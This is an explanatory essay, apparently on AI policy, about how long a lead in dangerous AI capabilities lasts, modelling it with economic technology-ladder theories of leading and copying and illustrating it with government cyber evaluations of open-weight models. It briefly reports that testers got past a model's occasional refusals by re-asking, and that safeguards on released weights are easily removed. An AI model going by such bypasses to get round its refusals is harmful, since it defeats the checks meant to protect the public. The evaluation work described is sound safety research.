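# How long a lead in dangerous AI capabilities lasts: the technology-ladder model of copying and its fat tail

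## What a capability lead is and how it ends

A capability lead in artificial intelligence is the period when only one developer has a system with a particular capability. Leads matter most when the capability is dangerous. A company whose model can break into well-defended computer networks can monitor its users, restrict access, or keep the model in-house. These measures become less effective once a rival has a similar model, and less effective still once anyone can download one. The length of the lead therefore affects how much time governments, software makers and hospitals have to prepare.

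Economists have a simple model of leading and copying in which technology is a ladder, and each rung multiplies what the technology can do by a fixed factor. A leader climbs the ladder, and followers copy the leader at random moments. The distance between them is usually small but occasionally very large. Whether the model predicts anything useful about dangerous AI depends a good deal on how we define that distance.

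### Gap, lag and lead duration

The frontier is the highest capability any developer has reached at a given date, and a follower is a developer below it who may reproduce what the leader can do. The date a lead starts depends on whether unreleased models count. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, after internal tests of its unreleased model Astra, it could not rule out critical hacking ability. The lead would start on that date or a little earlier if internal models count, and later if only released models do.

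The gap is the difference in capability between leader and follower on a given date, measured in rungs or as a ratio. The lag is the time since the frontier first reached the follower's current level. The lead duration is the time from when a given capability first appears to when a follower reproduces it.

Suppose a leader reaches rung 1 on 1 January, rung 2 on 1 July, rung 3 on 1 October, rung 4 on 1 November and rung 5 on 1 December. A follower reaches rung 1 on 1 August and rung 2 on 1 December, then struggles and doesn't reach rung 5 until a year later.

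| Date | Leader | Follower | Gap | Lag | Lead duration of the leader's newest rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | rung 2 | rung 1 | 1 rung | 8 months | 5 months |
| 1 December | rung 5 | rung 2 | 3 rungs | 5 months | 12 months |

Between September and December, the follower's time lag shrank even though the capability gap grew, because the leader had sped up. The shorter lag in December could not be used to predict how long rung 5 would stay exclusive.

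Something milder happened in April 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI computes from many separate tests. On 20 April the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. It scored 151.60, and OpenAI's best released model stood at 157.73. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.35. The gap to OpenAI went from 6.1 points to almost 7.8, a jump of about a quarter. The lag hardly moved: Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed Kimi's level on 18 November 2025, so it went from 153 days to 156. (The scores have error bars several points wide, so this is an illustration of the arithmetic more than a verdict on who was ahead by how much.)

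Many people use "gap" loosely to mean a lag in the sense above. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), for example, defines a gap as a difference between two dates.

Anyone can measure a lag from today's scores, but no one knows how long a lead lasts until it is over. In an example from the post *How far behind are open models?*, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and it crossed several score thresholds that no open model had crossed. DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, crossed some of the same thresholds on 20 January 2025. The lead on those scores therefore lasted 4.3 months, which was also DeepSeek's lag on the day R1 was released. The post assigns this figure to January, when the lead ended, because counting leads that are still running would distort comparisons between periods. That is a sensible choice, but it doesn't show how long this week's best model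 will stay ahead. Estimating that requires a theory of copying.

### Dangerous capabilities and thresholds

Developers have written down what they consider dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could lead to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three areas:

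- In biology and chemistry, one threshold is a model that gives real help to a novice, someone with only basic relevant training, in making a known biological or chemical threat.
- In cybersecurity, the higher of two thresholds ("Critical") includes a model that finds unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and builds working exploits for them with no human involved. An exploit is code that turns a flaw into access or control.
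- In AI research, the Critical threshold includes a model that brings about a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months.

OpenAI began rewriting the document in August 2026, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so its wording may change. But OpenAI has already applied the cyber threshold, designating Astra as its first model at the Critical level in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026.

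Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers the same areas and adds large-scale manipulation on an exploratory basis. A model reaches its top level for AI research if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Google sets its critical levels by identifying the main paths to severe harm and the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow one.

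An attacker needs the whole "minimal set", so reaching a threshold matters more than an average score. An attacker who can do nine steps out of ten may achieve nothing. In July 2026 two government bodies that test models, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluated Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Models get partial credit for each stage on the way to a full exploit. The last stage is running any code one likes on the target machine. Kimi K3 completed it on none of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models completed it on an average of 20. The average scores alone would look like steady catching up, since Kimi K3 scored 32%, against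 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model of the month before.

Averages can mislead the other way too. The same testers set Kimi K3 loose on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network in 32 steps, and it got to step 17 on average. That sounds like failure. In one of its ten attempts, however, it finished the whole attack. An attacker who can afford ten tries may care about that one and not at all about the mean. (The simulated network had no active defenders, so finishing it is still some way from robbing a bank.)

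A lead is specific to one capability at one standard of reliability, so a single follower can trail the frontier by several different amounts. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about level with a December 2025 model overall and with a February 2026 model in cyber. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on its general index and still be very capable in its own domain. Such a model could end a lead in a dangerous capability while the general index still showed a large gap.

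### The events that end a lead

"Reproduced by a follower" can mean at least three different dates.

The earliest end point is the day the first rival developer has the capability. From then on, the leader can no longer keep it out of the world by its own decision. If the rival also keeps its model on its own servers, two companies are watching users instead of one, which is worse, but access is still controlled. Outsiders may not notice, because the rival can reproduce the capability and keep the model for internal use. In that case reproduction has happened, but availability, meaning that outsiders can use the rival's model, has not.

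Another milestone is the day the first open-weight model has the capability. From then on, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without going through a company.

The last date is the day most developers have the capability. This date matters to someone designing a rule or an agreement among developers, because they can use it to work out how many firms the rule would have to bind.

The first rival cannot come later than the other two, but those two can come in either order. Most developers might have a capability before anyone publishes weights that include it, or an open release might come while most developers still could not build such a model themselves. If the first rival publishes its weights, its arrival and the open release can fall on the same date. With "The Last Ones", for example, four publicly released closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's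 own service, had already finished the attack when UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot had promised for the end of that July. It is valid to measure the lead either to when the first company lost its monopoly on this attack or to when the attack became downloadable, but the two measures give different durations.

### The wait for open weights as preparation time

AISI cares most about the open-weight date. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* it describes the wait before that date as "preparation time" for cyber defenders. The reasoning starts from what the developer of a closed model can do: watch for misuse, ban users, improve safeguards when someone gets round them, and withdraw the model altogether. Publishing the weights gives all this up permanently. Users can strip out the safeguards, and copies circulate on private machines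 that nobody monitors. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not help much, since people with the weights can often undo it easily. (With DeepSeek V4-Pro, AISI did not even need to. The model occasionally refused a task, and the testers simply asked again.)

By AISI's mid-2026 estimate, open models lag behind closed models in cyber capabilities by four to seven months. During that time, defenders with access to the closed model can find and fix vulnerabilities first. After that, attackers may have a similar tool with the safeguards removed.

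The idea is older than AISI's term for it. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued that controlling which systems exist and how they spread gets less feasible as the number of developers grows. They urged a complementary effort to reduce the harm from the spread that still occurs. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the window an "adaptation buffer". She argues that training the best model of the day gets more expensive every year, but matching any fixed level of performance gets rapidly cheaper. Performance that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be matched a couple of years later on a gaming chip in a laptop. Trying to forever hold back a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, would therefore require ever more intrusive controls that work less and less well. She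 thinks it is better to delay the spread a little and use the time to teach the operators of critical infrastructure what is coming, build defensive tools with the best models, stockpile protective equipment and screen orders for synthetic DNA.

I don't think preparation time and lead duration are quite the same thing, though they are close.

Toner's buffer begins once people can see clearly what attackers will soon be able to do, which can be before any model does it. It can also begin late, because defenders don't prepare for an internal model they have never heard of. It can end without any new release if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, a possibility Toner raises.

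The protection a month's lead gives also depends on the danger. Google recommends only moderate security for the weights of models that cross its cyber threshold, partly because people could respond to a theft with automated defences and social adaptation. For biological and similar weapons, it notes that some defences are hard to build. Six months might be enough to patch a great deal of software, but it is a short time to develop and stockpile a vaccine.

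### Waiting for a six

The simplest assumption about how long a lead lasts is that the follower has the same chance of copying the leader every month. For example, if the follower rolls a die once a month and copies the leader on a six, the average wait is six months. The chance that the follower is still waiting after six rolls is (5/6)^6, or about 33%, and after twelve rolls it is about 11%.

Each throw of the die is independent, so a follower who has thrown for a year without a six still faces an average wait of six months, the same as on the first day. Real laboratories surely differ somewhat. A team that has spent a year on a problem usually knows more than one that started this morning, and if Toner is right about falling costs, the monthly chance ought to rise as a capability ages. A constant chance is a starting point because it keeps the mathematics easy and requires only one number.

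That number is the copying rate, written μ: the chance per unit of time that a follower copies the leader. Swap the monthly throw for a daily one with a proportionately smaller chance, then an hourly one, and the waiting times settle into what mathematicians call the exponential distribution. The chance that the follower has still not copied after a time *t* is

e^(−μ*t*),

where e is about 2.718. The average wait is 1/μ. With μ at one-sixth per month that is again six months, but half of all waits are over in a little more than four, and a minority of long ones pull the average up.

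Very long waits are rare, and each doubling of the wait cuts the chance by a larger factor. Going from one year to two cuts it by a factor of about 7, and going from two years to four by a factor of about 55.

A quantity has a fat tail when extreme values become rarer only as a power of their size, so that each doubling of the size cuts the chance by the same factor, however large the size already is. The same die can produce a fat tail. A pot starts at £1 and doubles after every monthly throw that is not a six, and the game ends at the first six. About half of all games end with £8 or less. But each doubling needs only one more throw without a six, so a pot of at least £2 million is five-sixths as likely as a pot of at least £1 million. The pot therefore has a fat tail, although the waiting time, which comes from the same throws, has a thin one. About one game in 38 gets through twenty throws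 without a six. That wait is only a bit over three times the average, but by then the pot holds more than £1 million.

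## One leader and one follower on a technology ladder

Suppose the pot in the die game stands for a leader's capability divided by a follower's, and returns to one whenever the follower throws a six and copies the leader. Economists developed almost the same arithmetic to explain why economies grow. They disagree about how much a follower gains each time it copies, and the size of that gain can matter more than how often it copies.

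### From creative destruction to leaders and followers

In 1992 the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt published a model in which growth comes from a sequence of inventions. Firms pay for research, and inventions arrive at random, more often when firms pay for more research. Each invention multiplies productivity by a fixed factor and makes the previous one obsolete. In *Lessons from Schumpeterian Growth Theory*, Aghion, Akcigit and Howitt call this process creative destruction, Joseph Schumpeter's term.

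For a given amount of research, the chance of a new invention is constant, like the chance of rolling a six. If λ (lambda) is the average number of inventions, or rungs, per month and each multiplies capability by s, then the average time between rungs is 1/λ months and the average growth rate is g = λ ln s (Wang, 2024, *Technology Advancement and Growth*). A rung every two months, each worth a 20% improvement, gives growth of about 9% a month.

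The owner of the latest invention has a monopoly but little reason to invent again, because its next product would only replace its current one. An outsider would gain the whole monopoly, so outsiders do the research. They know that somebody will displace them in turn, so they discount an invention's future profits by the interest rate plus the rate at which new inventions arrive. A lead is therefore worth less to them when they expect faster progress.

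In the 1992 model, nobody trails the leader by several rungs, because every researcher starts from the latest invention, whoever made it, and the displaced firm drops out. *Growth with Quality-Improving Innovations* (Aghion and Howitt, 2004) gives a simplified version for undergraduates in which a monopoly lasts exactly one period, after which anyone can make a product of the same quality. That assumption is reasonable for studying growth, but it fixes the length of a lead in advance.

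Later economists kept the ladder and let the follower stay on it. Howitt, in *Endogenous Growth and Cross-Country Income Differences*, assumes full copying, meaning that a backward industry that innovates reaches the world's best technology, however far behind it was. Other economists let a firm climb only one rung per success, so it has to draw level with its rival before it can pass. Chen and Ming (2022) use this kind of step-by-step model in *R&D Heterogeneity and Countercyclical Productivity Dispersion*.

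### The gap in rungs

Full copying is the easier case to work out. A leader gains rungs at rate λ, a follower copies at rate μ, and neither rate depends on what the other does. The follower never invents anything, so it can catch up with the leader but can't overtake it.

Only two kinds of event can happen in this race. The next one is a climb by the leader with probability λ/(λ+μ), or a copy by the follower with probability μ/(λ+μ). (If the two are already level, a copy changes nothing.)

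To find today's gap, look backwards and count the leader's climbs since the last copy. A gap of exactly *n* rungs means that the last *n* events were all climbs and the event before them was a copy. The events are independent, so their probabilities multiply:

P(gap = *n*) = (μ/(λ+μ)) × (λ/(λ+μ))^*n*

The gap is *n* rungs or more exactly when the last *n* events were all climbs, which has probability (λ/(λ+μ))^*n*. The average gap is λ/μ, which is the average number of rungs the leader climbs between one copy and the next.

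The formula applies once the race has run long enough that the follower has very likely copied the leader at least once. Copying moves the follower to the frontier from any position, so the starting positions no longer matter after the first copy.

Suppose, using made-up rates, that on average the leader climbs one rung every two months and the follower copies every five months. Then λ is 0.5 per month, μ is 0.2 per month, and the average gap is 2.5 rungs. The most common gap is zero, which occurs 29% of the time. The two are one rung apart 20% of the time and two rungs apart 15% of the time. Five events in seven are climbs, so the chance of a gap of six or more is (5/7)^6, or about 13%.

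A six-rung gap usually reflects both a slow follower and a leader that has climbed faster than normal. When the gap is exactly six rungs, the last copy happened ten months earlier on average, but the leader normally needs twelve months to climb six rungs.

Gaps measured in rungs have a thin tail, like the waits. A gap of twelve or more is about 7.5 times rarer than a gap of six or more.

### The gap as a ratio

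Each rung multiplies capability, so the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's grows exponentially with the number of rungs between them. If each rung raises capability by 20%, a leader six rungs ahead has about three times the follower's capability, and a leader twelve rungs ahead has nearly nine times.

The mathematics is simpler if the frontier grows smoothly, which happens in the limit as the rungs become smaller and more frequent while g = λ ln s stays fixed. The leader's progress is then deterministic, and only the timing of the follower's copying is random.

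Let *t* be the time since the last copy. The follower still has the capability that the frontier had then, so the leader's capability is now e^(g*t*) times the follower's. That ratio exceeds some number *x* once *t* is longer than ln *x* / g. With a constant copying rate, the chance that the last copy lies more than *t* in the past is e^(−μ*t*), the same formula as for the wait until the next one. Putting the two together gives

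P(ratio > *x*) = e^(−μ ln *x* / g) = *x*^(−μ/g)

This is a power law, so the ratio has a fat tail. As with the pot, each doubling of the ratio takes the same number of months, so it always cuts the chance by the same factor.

The table keeps the follower who copies every five months on average and tries two speeds for the frontier.

| Months since the last copy | Chance that it is longer | Ratio if capability doubles every 6 months | Ratio if capability doubles every 3 months |
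|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 1.4 | 2 |
| 6 | 30% | 2 | 4 |
| 12 | 9% | 4 | 16 |
| 24 | 0.8% | 16 | 256 |

With the slower frontier, the average ratio is μ/(μ−g), or about 2.4. The average is infinite whenever μ is at or below g, as it is with the faster frontier.

With the slower frontier, each doubling of the ratio multiplies its chance by 0.30, so extreme cases get rarer faster than they get bigger and add less and less to the average. With the faster frontier, each doubling multiplies the chance by 0.55. Because that is more than half, each doubling adds more to the average than the one before, and the sum grows without limit. The break-even point is a frontier that doubles in the time it takes for the chance that the follower is still waiting to fall by half, which is about three and a half months for this follower.

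Any particular gap is finite, even though the average is infinite. If the two parties start level in the faster race, the average ratio across many runs is about 40 after five years and about 300 after ten, and it keeps rising. At both dates, half the runs have a ratio of 2.2 or less. Nearly all of the average comes from a few runs in which the follower has gone years without copying. For planning around such a lead, the probability that the ratio passes a particular value is more useful than the average, because that probability is stable.

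Smooth growth also leaves out the leader's lucky streaks, when it climbs several rungs in quick succession. With distinct rungs, the average ratio becomes infinite once each rung multiplies capability by at least 1 + μ/λ, which is 1.4 in the example. If each rung raised capability by 45%, g would be about 0.186 per month, just under μ, and the smooth formula would give a finite average of about 14. The true average would be infinite because of the lucky streaks.

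Howitt's model leads to the same power law. Each industry in a country jumps to the world frontier at a constant rate, which corresponds to μ here. In the long run, the share of industries with productivity at or below a fraction *a* of the frontier's is *a*^(μ/g), a result Howitt credits to his 1998 textbook with Aghion. Substituting *a* = 1/*x* gives the formula above. When a follower is at less than 1/*x* of the frontier, the leader has more than *x* times its capability, and the chance of that is *x*^(−μ/g).

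The result takes a neater form if the frontier's growth is proportional to the rate of innovation. Write g = σμ, where σ (sigma) measures how much each innovation adds to the knowledge everyone shares. The exponent μ/g is then 1/σ, and the share of industries at or below *a* is

H(*a*) = *a*^(1/σ)

Howitt points out that when σ is one, so that μ equals g, industries are spread evenly between zero and the frontier. An industry is as likely to be near 10% of the frontier as near 90%, and the average industry is halfway up. But 1% of industries are below a hundredth of the frontier and 0.1% are below a thousandth, and this tail is just heavy enough to make the average of the leader's multiple infinite.

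More generally, the follower's average fraction of the frontier is μ/(μ+g), which is always between zero and one. Even in the faster race in the table, the follower has 46% of the leader's capability on average. So the lead has a fat tail when we measure it as the leader's capability divided by the follower's, but not when we invert that ratio or count rungs or months. The fat tail therefore matters only if the danger grows with the leader's multiple of the follower's capability.

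A constant μ also depends on a growing research budget. Howitt assumes that the cost of each innovation rises in proportion to the frontier, so a follower must raise its budget as fast as the frontier grows to keep copying at the same rate.

### Catching up one rung at a time

Full copying favors followers, because the further behind they are, the more they gain from one success. Aghion and Howitt show that, as a result, a country that keeps innovating at any positive rate, however small, eventually grows as fast as the leading countries, though it may stay far behind them. Only a country that never innovates keeps falling further behind.

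They use this to explain why, since the middle of the twentieth century, incomes in rich and most middle-income countries have grown roughly in parallel while the poorest countries have fallen further behind. By one estimate they cite, the income ratio between the richest and poorest groups of countries grew by a factor of 2.6 between 1960 and 1995. Full copying fits this pattern reasonably well if the copying rate is positive for most countries and close to zero for the rest.

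With step-by-step copying, a success closes only one rung of the gap. In a stable race, the pair must move from a gap of *n* to a gap of *n*+1 as often as it moves back. The leader causes the first kind of move at rate λ, and the follower causes the second at rate μ, so

λ × P(gap = *n*) = μ × P(gap = *n*+1)

Each gap is therefore λ/μ times as likely as the gap one rung smaller. If μ is greater than λ, the probabilities shrink as the gap grows, and the average gap is λ/(μ−λ). If μ is less than λ, the probabilities would have to keep growing with the gap, so they couldn't add up to one. The gap then has no stable distribution, and the follower falls behind without limit.

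At the earlier rates, the leader climbs a rung every two months and the follower has a success every five months. A step-by-step follower therefore falls behind by 0.3 rungs a month on average. If the two start level, the expected gap after five years is about 19 rungs, compared with 2.5 for a full copier with the same number of successes. At 20% per rung, 19 rungs is a ratio of roughly thirty to one.

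Even if the follower's pace μ equals the leader's pace λ, the gap tends to widen over time by chance alone. It keeps returning to zero, but the average wait between returns is infinite.

A step-by-step follower can keep up if it is quick enough. One that gains a rung about every six weeks (a rate of 0.7 per month) is an average of 2.5 rungs behind the same leader. Each gap size is as likely as it is for the full copier who succeeds every five months, because λ/μ is now 0.5/0.7, or 5/7 again. A researcher could not tell the two followers apart from a list of gaps on random dates, and would have to watch whether the gaps close all at once or rung by rung.

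The difference would show up quickly if the leader began to climb a rung every month instead of every two. The full copier's average gap would double, from 2.5 rungs to five. The step-by-step follower would still gain only 0.7 rungs a month, so it could never again catch up for long. This makes the kind of copying a more pressing question for AI developers than the size of today's gap, which is compatible with either kind.

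The evidence on firms supports full copying less than the evidence on countries does. *Market Concentration and the Productivity Slowdown* (Olmstead-Rumsey, 2020) cites research finding that output per worker grew by 3.6% a year over the 2000s at the most productive firms in each industry worldwide, and by 0.4% at other firms. If every firm copied the frontier in full at a constant rate, both groups should grow at the same speed in the long run. The figures fit slow step-by-step copying or a falling copying rate better, but they don't prove either, since the group of top firms changes from year to year and a decade may be too short to show long-run growth.

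### When firms choose how hard to try

All these formulas treat λ and μ as fixed, but firms choose how much to spend on research, and the size of the gap may affect that choice. This could help the follower. Wang sketches a model in which imitation closes part of the remaining distance to the frontier, so the same effort achieves more when the distance is larger. Producers therefore put more work into imitation when they are further behind.

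In Chen and Ming's model, two rival firms choose how much research effort to make at each size of the gap between them. A firm's profit rises with its lead, research gets more expensive the more of it a firm does, and the firm that is behind also gets some imitation for free. Successes come at random, and each one moves a firm up one rung.

Chen and Ming first look for a pair of research plans that neither firm would want to change. At each possible gap, a firm compares the cost of a little more research with the value of being one rung higher, given what its rival is doing. The two plans, together with the free imitation, give the rate at which the gap widens or narrows from each starting point. The rest of the method is much like the balance argument above, with one equation for each gap and rates that vary from gap to gap.

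If both firms have the same research costs, the expected gap is zero in the long run, as each is equally likely to be ahead. Chen and Ming then fit the model to data on American manufacturers from 1970 to 2010, with research costing one firm about 55% more than the other. The cheaper firm leads 82% of the time, the two are level 13% of the time, and the cheaper firm trails 4% of the time. Its average lead is 1.13 rungs. (Strictly, their formula counts how often the pair arrives at each gap, not how long it stays there, so true shares of time would be somewhat different.)

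We can learn little about very large gaps from these results, because Chen and Ming cap the gap at two rungs. If the leader innovates when it is already two rungs ahead, the follower moves up one rung automatically, so the leader stops doing research until its rival gets closer. They defend the cap by arguing that old patents expire, or that a new firm may replace a hopeless straggler. But they also say that no evidence establishes where the cap should be, and that the gap will be near the cap much of the time unless imitation is easy. The gap can therefore look stable in their model even if the follower would fall behind for ever without the cap.

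The more useful lesson for the simple model is that a single shock can change both rates. Chen and Ming simulate a shock that cuts the industry's profits by about 20%. The cheaper firm responds with more research and the more expensive firm with less, and the gap widens for a while before it narrows again. On the ladder, λ rises while μ falls. A model with two fixed, independent rates can't represent this, so it would understate how wide the gap gets after such a shock.

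Olmstead-Rumsey drops the assumption that every success moves a firm up exactly one rung. Firms still choose their effort, but the size of each step is random. One rung is a 5% improvement in quality, and the gap can't exceed 16 rungs, where the leader's quality is about 2.2 times the follower's. For a follower at the maximum gap, the chance of climbing *k* rungs at once is proportional to *k*^(−φ). A larger φ (phi) makes big steps rarer, and as φ grows very large, the model turns into step-by-step copying.

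She compares two values of φ chosen to match American productivity growth, 1.25 for 1994 to 2003 and 1.75 for the slower years from 2004 to 2017. At 1.25, about 12% of successes bring the most distant follower even with the leader or past it, compared with only about 4% at 1.75.

When big steps are rarer, the gaps between firms are wider. Fewer pairs are close to level, the leader's average share of the market rises from 43% to 47%, and research spending falls from 1.5% of the economy to 0.9%. Olmstead-Rumsey describes the distribution of gaps as having fatter tails, meaning that more pairs are far apart. Because gaps are capped at 16 rungs, the distribution can't follow a power law out to extreme values.

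When big leaps become rarer, the gaps widen only because firms change how much research they do. Followers see less hope of catching up and do less research, while leaders have less fear of losing their place and do more. When Olmstead-Rumsey made big leaps rarer but held every firm's effort at its old level, the gaps narrowed. A discouraged follower succeeds least often when it is furthest behind, so a formula with a constant copying rate would make very wide gaps look rarer than they are.

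## Many developers copying one another

In the simple race, the leader does all the inventing and the follower only copies. Real developers do both, and most have several rivals to copy from. *Innovation and Imitation* (Benhabib, Brunet and Hager, 2020) models a whole industry of such firms on one technology ladder. It first assumes so many firms that luck averages out, then turns to a finite number, *N*, where one firm's lucky streak can change the whole industry. The finite version is closer to AI, but its standard formulas are reliable only with far more firms than the handful of developers near the AI frontier, so it is safer to solve the case of two developers exactly.

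### An industry with countless firms

In each period, a fraction *a* of the firms on every rung climb one rung through their own inventions. Any firm that would otherwise stay on the lowest rung leapfrogs to one rung above the old frontier with probability *q*. Otherwise it copies a randomly chosen firm above it, so crowded rungs attract more copiers. The lowest rung therefore empties as a new one opens at the top, which moves the whole industry up one rung and keeps the number of occupied rungs, *m*, the same.

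In the long run, each rung holds *q*^(−1/(*m*−1)) times as many firms as the rung above it. With ten occupied rungs (*m* = 10) and a 10% chance of leapfrogging (*q* = 0.1), this multiple is about 1.29, which puts 24% of the firms on the lowest rung and 2.4% on the highest. The rate of invention *a* affects how quickly the industry settles into this pattern, but not the pattern itself.

If each rung multiplies capability by the same factor, this pattern is a power law in capability, with many weak firms and few strong ones. The power law is truncated because there are no firms outside the *m* occupied rungs. At 20% per rung, the best firm in a ten-rung industry has at most about 5.2 times the capability of the worst.

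This truncated power law differs from the one for a single follower, which had no upper limit and described how rarely the leader's multiple becomes very large. The truncated law describes how firms are distributed within a range of fixed width, so we can't use it to estimate how likely an extreme lead is.

The fixed width also depends on leapfrogging. Without it, only the top-rung firms that climb in each period stay at the top, so the top rung's share of the industry shrinks by a factor of *a* each time. The next rung down then empties in the same way, until nearly all firms share one rung. *Reconciling Models of Diffusion and Innovation* (Benhabib, Perla and Tonetti, 2017) finds the opposite failure in a related continuous-time model. If no firm ever jumps to the frontier, lucky inventors pull away and the ratio between the best and worst firms grows without limit. Both models need occasional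 jumps to the top to keep the spread between firms stable.

### Paying to catch up

So far *m* is an assumption. Benhabib, Brunet and Hager explain it by letting firms decide when to catch up. In the simplest case, a firm that fails to invent in a given period can pay a cost *C* and jump to the frontier. If it doesn't pay, it slips back one rung relative to the frontier. It should pay when

β × [V(frontier) − V(one rung further back)] > *C*,

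where V is the value of holding a given position, counting future profits, and β reflects the fact that the benefit comes a period later.

A place at the frontier is worth the same to every firm, but staying put is worth less to a firm that is further behind. The gain from jumping to the frontier therefore rises with distance, while the cost doesn't. As a result, a firm pays to jump only when its distance from the frontier reaches or exceeds a threshold, and then it always does. Each firm drifts back whenever it fails to invent, until it reaches the threshold, jumps and starts again. In the long run this spreads the firms evenly over the rungs between the threshold and the frontier.

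There is also a threshold when a payment buys a random draw, which may be a leap to the top or a copy of some other firm. A firm further down can gain from more of the possible draws, and gains more from each. (The proof takes for granted that a higher position is always worth more, and in this second case that the industry settles into a steady pattern.)

This contradicts the constant copying rate of the simple race, because a follower just behind the leader makes no effort to copy, while a distant one always tries. In Olmstead-Rumsey's model, distant followers gave up instead. The results differ because here a single payment of the same size covers any distance, whereas in her model large steps are rare. Falling behind should make an AI developer copy if it can reproduce the frontier for much the same cost wherever it starts, but may discourage it if it has to work through every intermediate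 stage.

### A finite number of firms

In the finite version, each of the *N* firms climbs one rung with probability *a* per period. Independently, a laggard or new entrant copies that firm with probability μ. The copier lands on the rung where that firm began the period, so it ends up one rung behind if the firm has just climbed. The lowest firms then drop out until *N* remain. Nobody leapfrogs, and μ no longer depends on anyone's choice.

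To find how fast such an industry can advance, suppose for a moment that nobody drops out. Give each firm a score of e^(γ × rung), where γ is any positive number. One firm on rung 0 leaves an average of 1 − *a* + μ firms on rung 0 and *a* firms on rung 1. The average total score therefore grows each period by a factor of

1 + μ + *a*(e^γ − 1).

After *t* periods, a firm that has climbed at speed *v* has a score of e^(γ*vt*) all by itself. If that grows faster than the average total, the expected number of firms so high up must shrink towards zero. This happens whenever *v* exceeds

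v(γ) = (1/γ) log[1 + μ + *a*(e^γ − 1)].

Every choice of γ gives a valid speed limit, so the strictest limit is the minimum of v(γ), which occurs at a value of γ called γc. Mathematicians have proved that the top firm reaches this limit in the long run.

With *a* = 0.5 and μ = 0.2, γc is about 1.26 and the industry's limiting speed is about 0.72 rungs per period, compared with 0.5 for a firm on its own. The industry moves faster because copying spreads the advances of lucky firms and unlucky firms drop out.

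The same γc sets the typical distance between the best and worst firms. Going up the ladder, the number of firms falls by a factor of roughly e^γc per rung, or 3.5 in this example. *N* firms therefore run out after about

L0 = (log *N*)/γc

rungs. For 10,000 firms that is 7.3 rungs. For 100 million firms it is still only 14.6.

An industry with a finite number of firms moves more slowly than the limit. Benhabib and colleagues give the shortfall as π²v″(γc)/(2L0²), where v″(γc) measures how sharply v(γ) curves at its minimum. The shortfall shrinks very slowly as the number of firms, *N*, increases, because L0 grows only with the logarithm of *N*. With 10,000 firms, the speed would be about 0.70.

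The paper also describes a variant in which a firm goes out of business once it falls a set number of rungs, *L*, behind the leader. The number of firms then fluctuates around e^(γc*L*). This variant may suit some industries better, but it rules out very large gaps by assumption.

### Breakouts

Most of the time, the distribution of firms along the technology ladder keeps roughly the same shape. Occasionally one firm has a long run of successes and gets far ahead of the others. Firms that copy it end up ahead of nearly everyone else, so they rarely drop out, and other firms copy them in turn. Eventually a sizeable fraction of the industry uses technology descended from that firm's.

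The timing comes from a theory of advancing fronts by Brunet, Derrida and colleagues (2006), in *A phenomenological theory giving the full statistics of the position of fluctuating pulled fronts*. They assume that the chance of the leading particle getting an extra δ rungs ahead of its usual position falls as e^(−γcδ). They then work out how far such an excursion eventually moves the whole pack forward:

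(1/γc) × log(1 + K e^(γcδ)/L0³),

where K is a constant. The shift is negligible until e^(γcδ) is comparable to L0³. An excursion that large has a chance of around 1 in L0³, so one comes along about every L0³ periods. Its effects then spread through the pack much as heat spreads along a bar, which takes a time proportional to the square of the length, L0².

In the example with 10,000 firms, L0³ is about 390 periods and L0² about 54. These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because the theory leaves out constants of proportionality. But they suggest an industry that stays orderly for long stretches and then reorganises around one firm fairly quickly.

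As in the one-follower race, the tail is thin in rungs and fat as a ratio. If each rung multiplies capability by *s*, the chance that an excursion multiplies the leader's usual advantage by more than *x* falls as

*x*^(−γc/ln *s*),

which is a power law. At 20% per rung the exponent is about 6.9, so an excursion twice as large, as a ratio, is about 120 times rarer. That tail is fat by definition, but it would be hard to notice in practice.

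Brunet and colleagues also assume the exponential form only for excursions well above one rung and well below L0. Larger excursions are too rare to affect the average speed, so the theory works without describing them, but they are the part of the distribution that matters most to someone worried about one extraordinary lead.

All of this assumes that firms climb one rung at a time. *Genealogy and spatial distribution of the N-particle branching random walk* (Penington, Roberts and Talyigás, 2021) studies a model in which every particle leaves two offspring per period and the size of a single jump has a fat tail. One huge jump creates a new leader, whose descendants double in number each period and take over after about log₂ *N* periods, or 14 when *N* is 10,000. Until then, nearly all the other particles stay close to the bottom. The industry then ordinarily advances through breakouts, and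 even the gap in rungs has a fat tail. Uneven jumps in AI research would therefore matter more than the formulas for steady climbing suggest.

### Which results have proofs

The results for countless firms have proofs, subject to the assumptions already mentioned. The finite version is a mixture.

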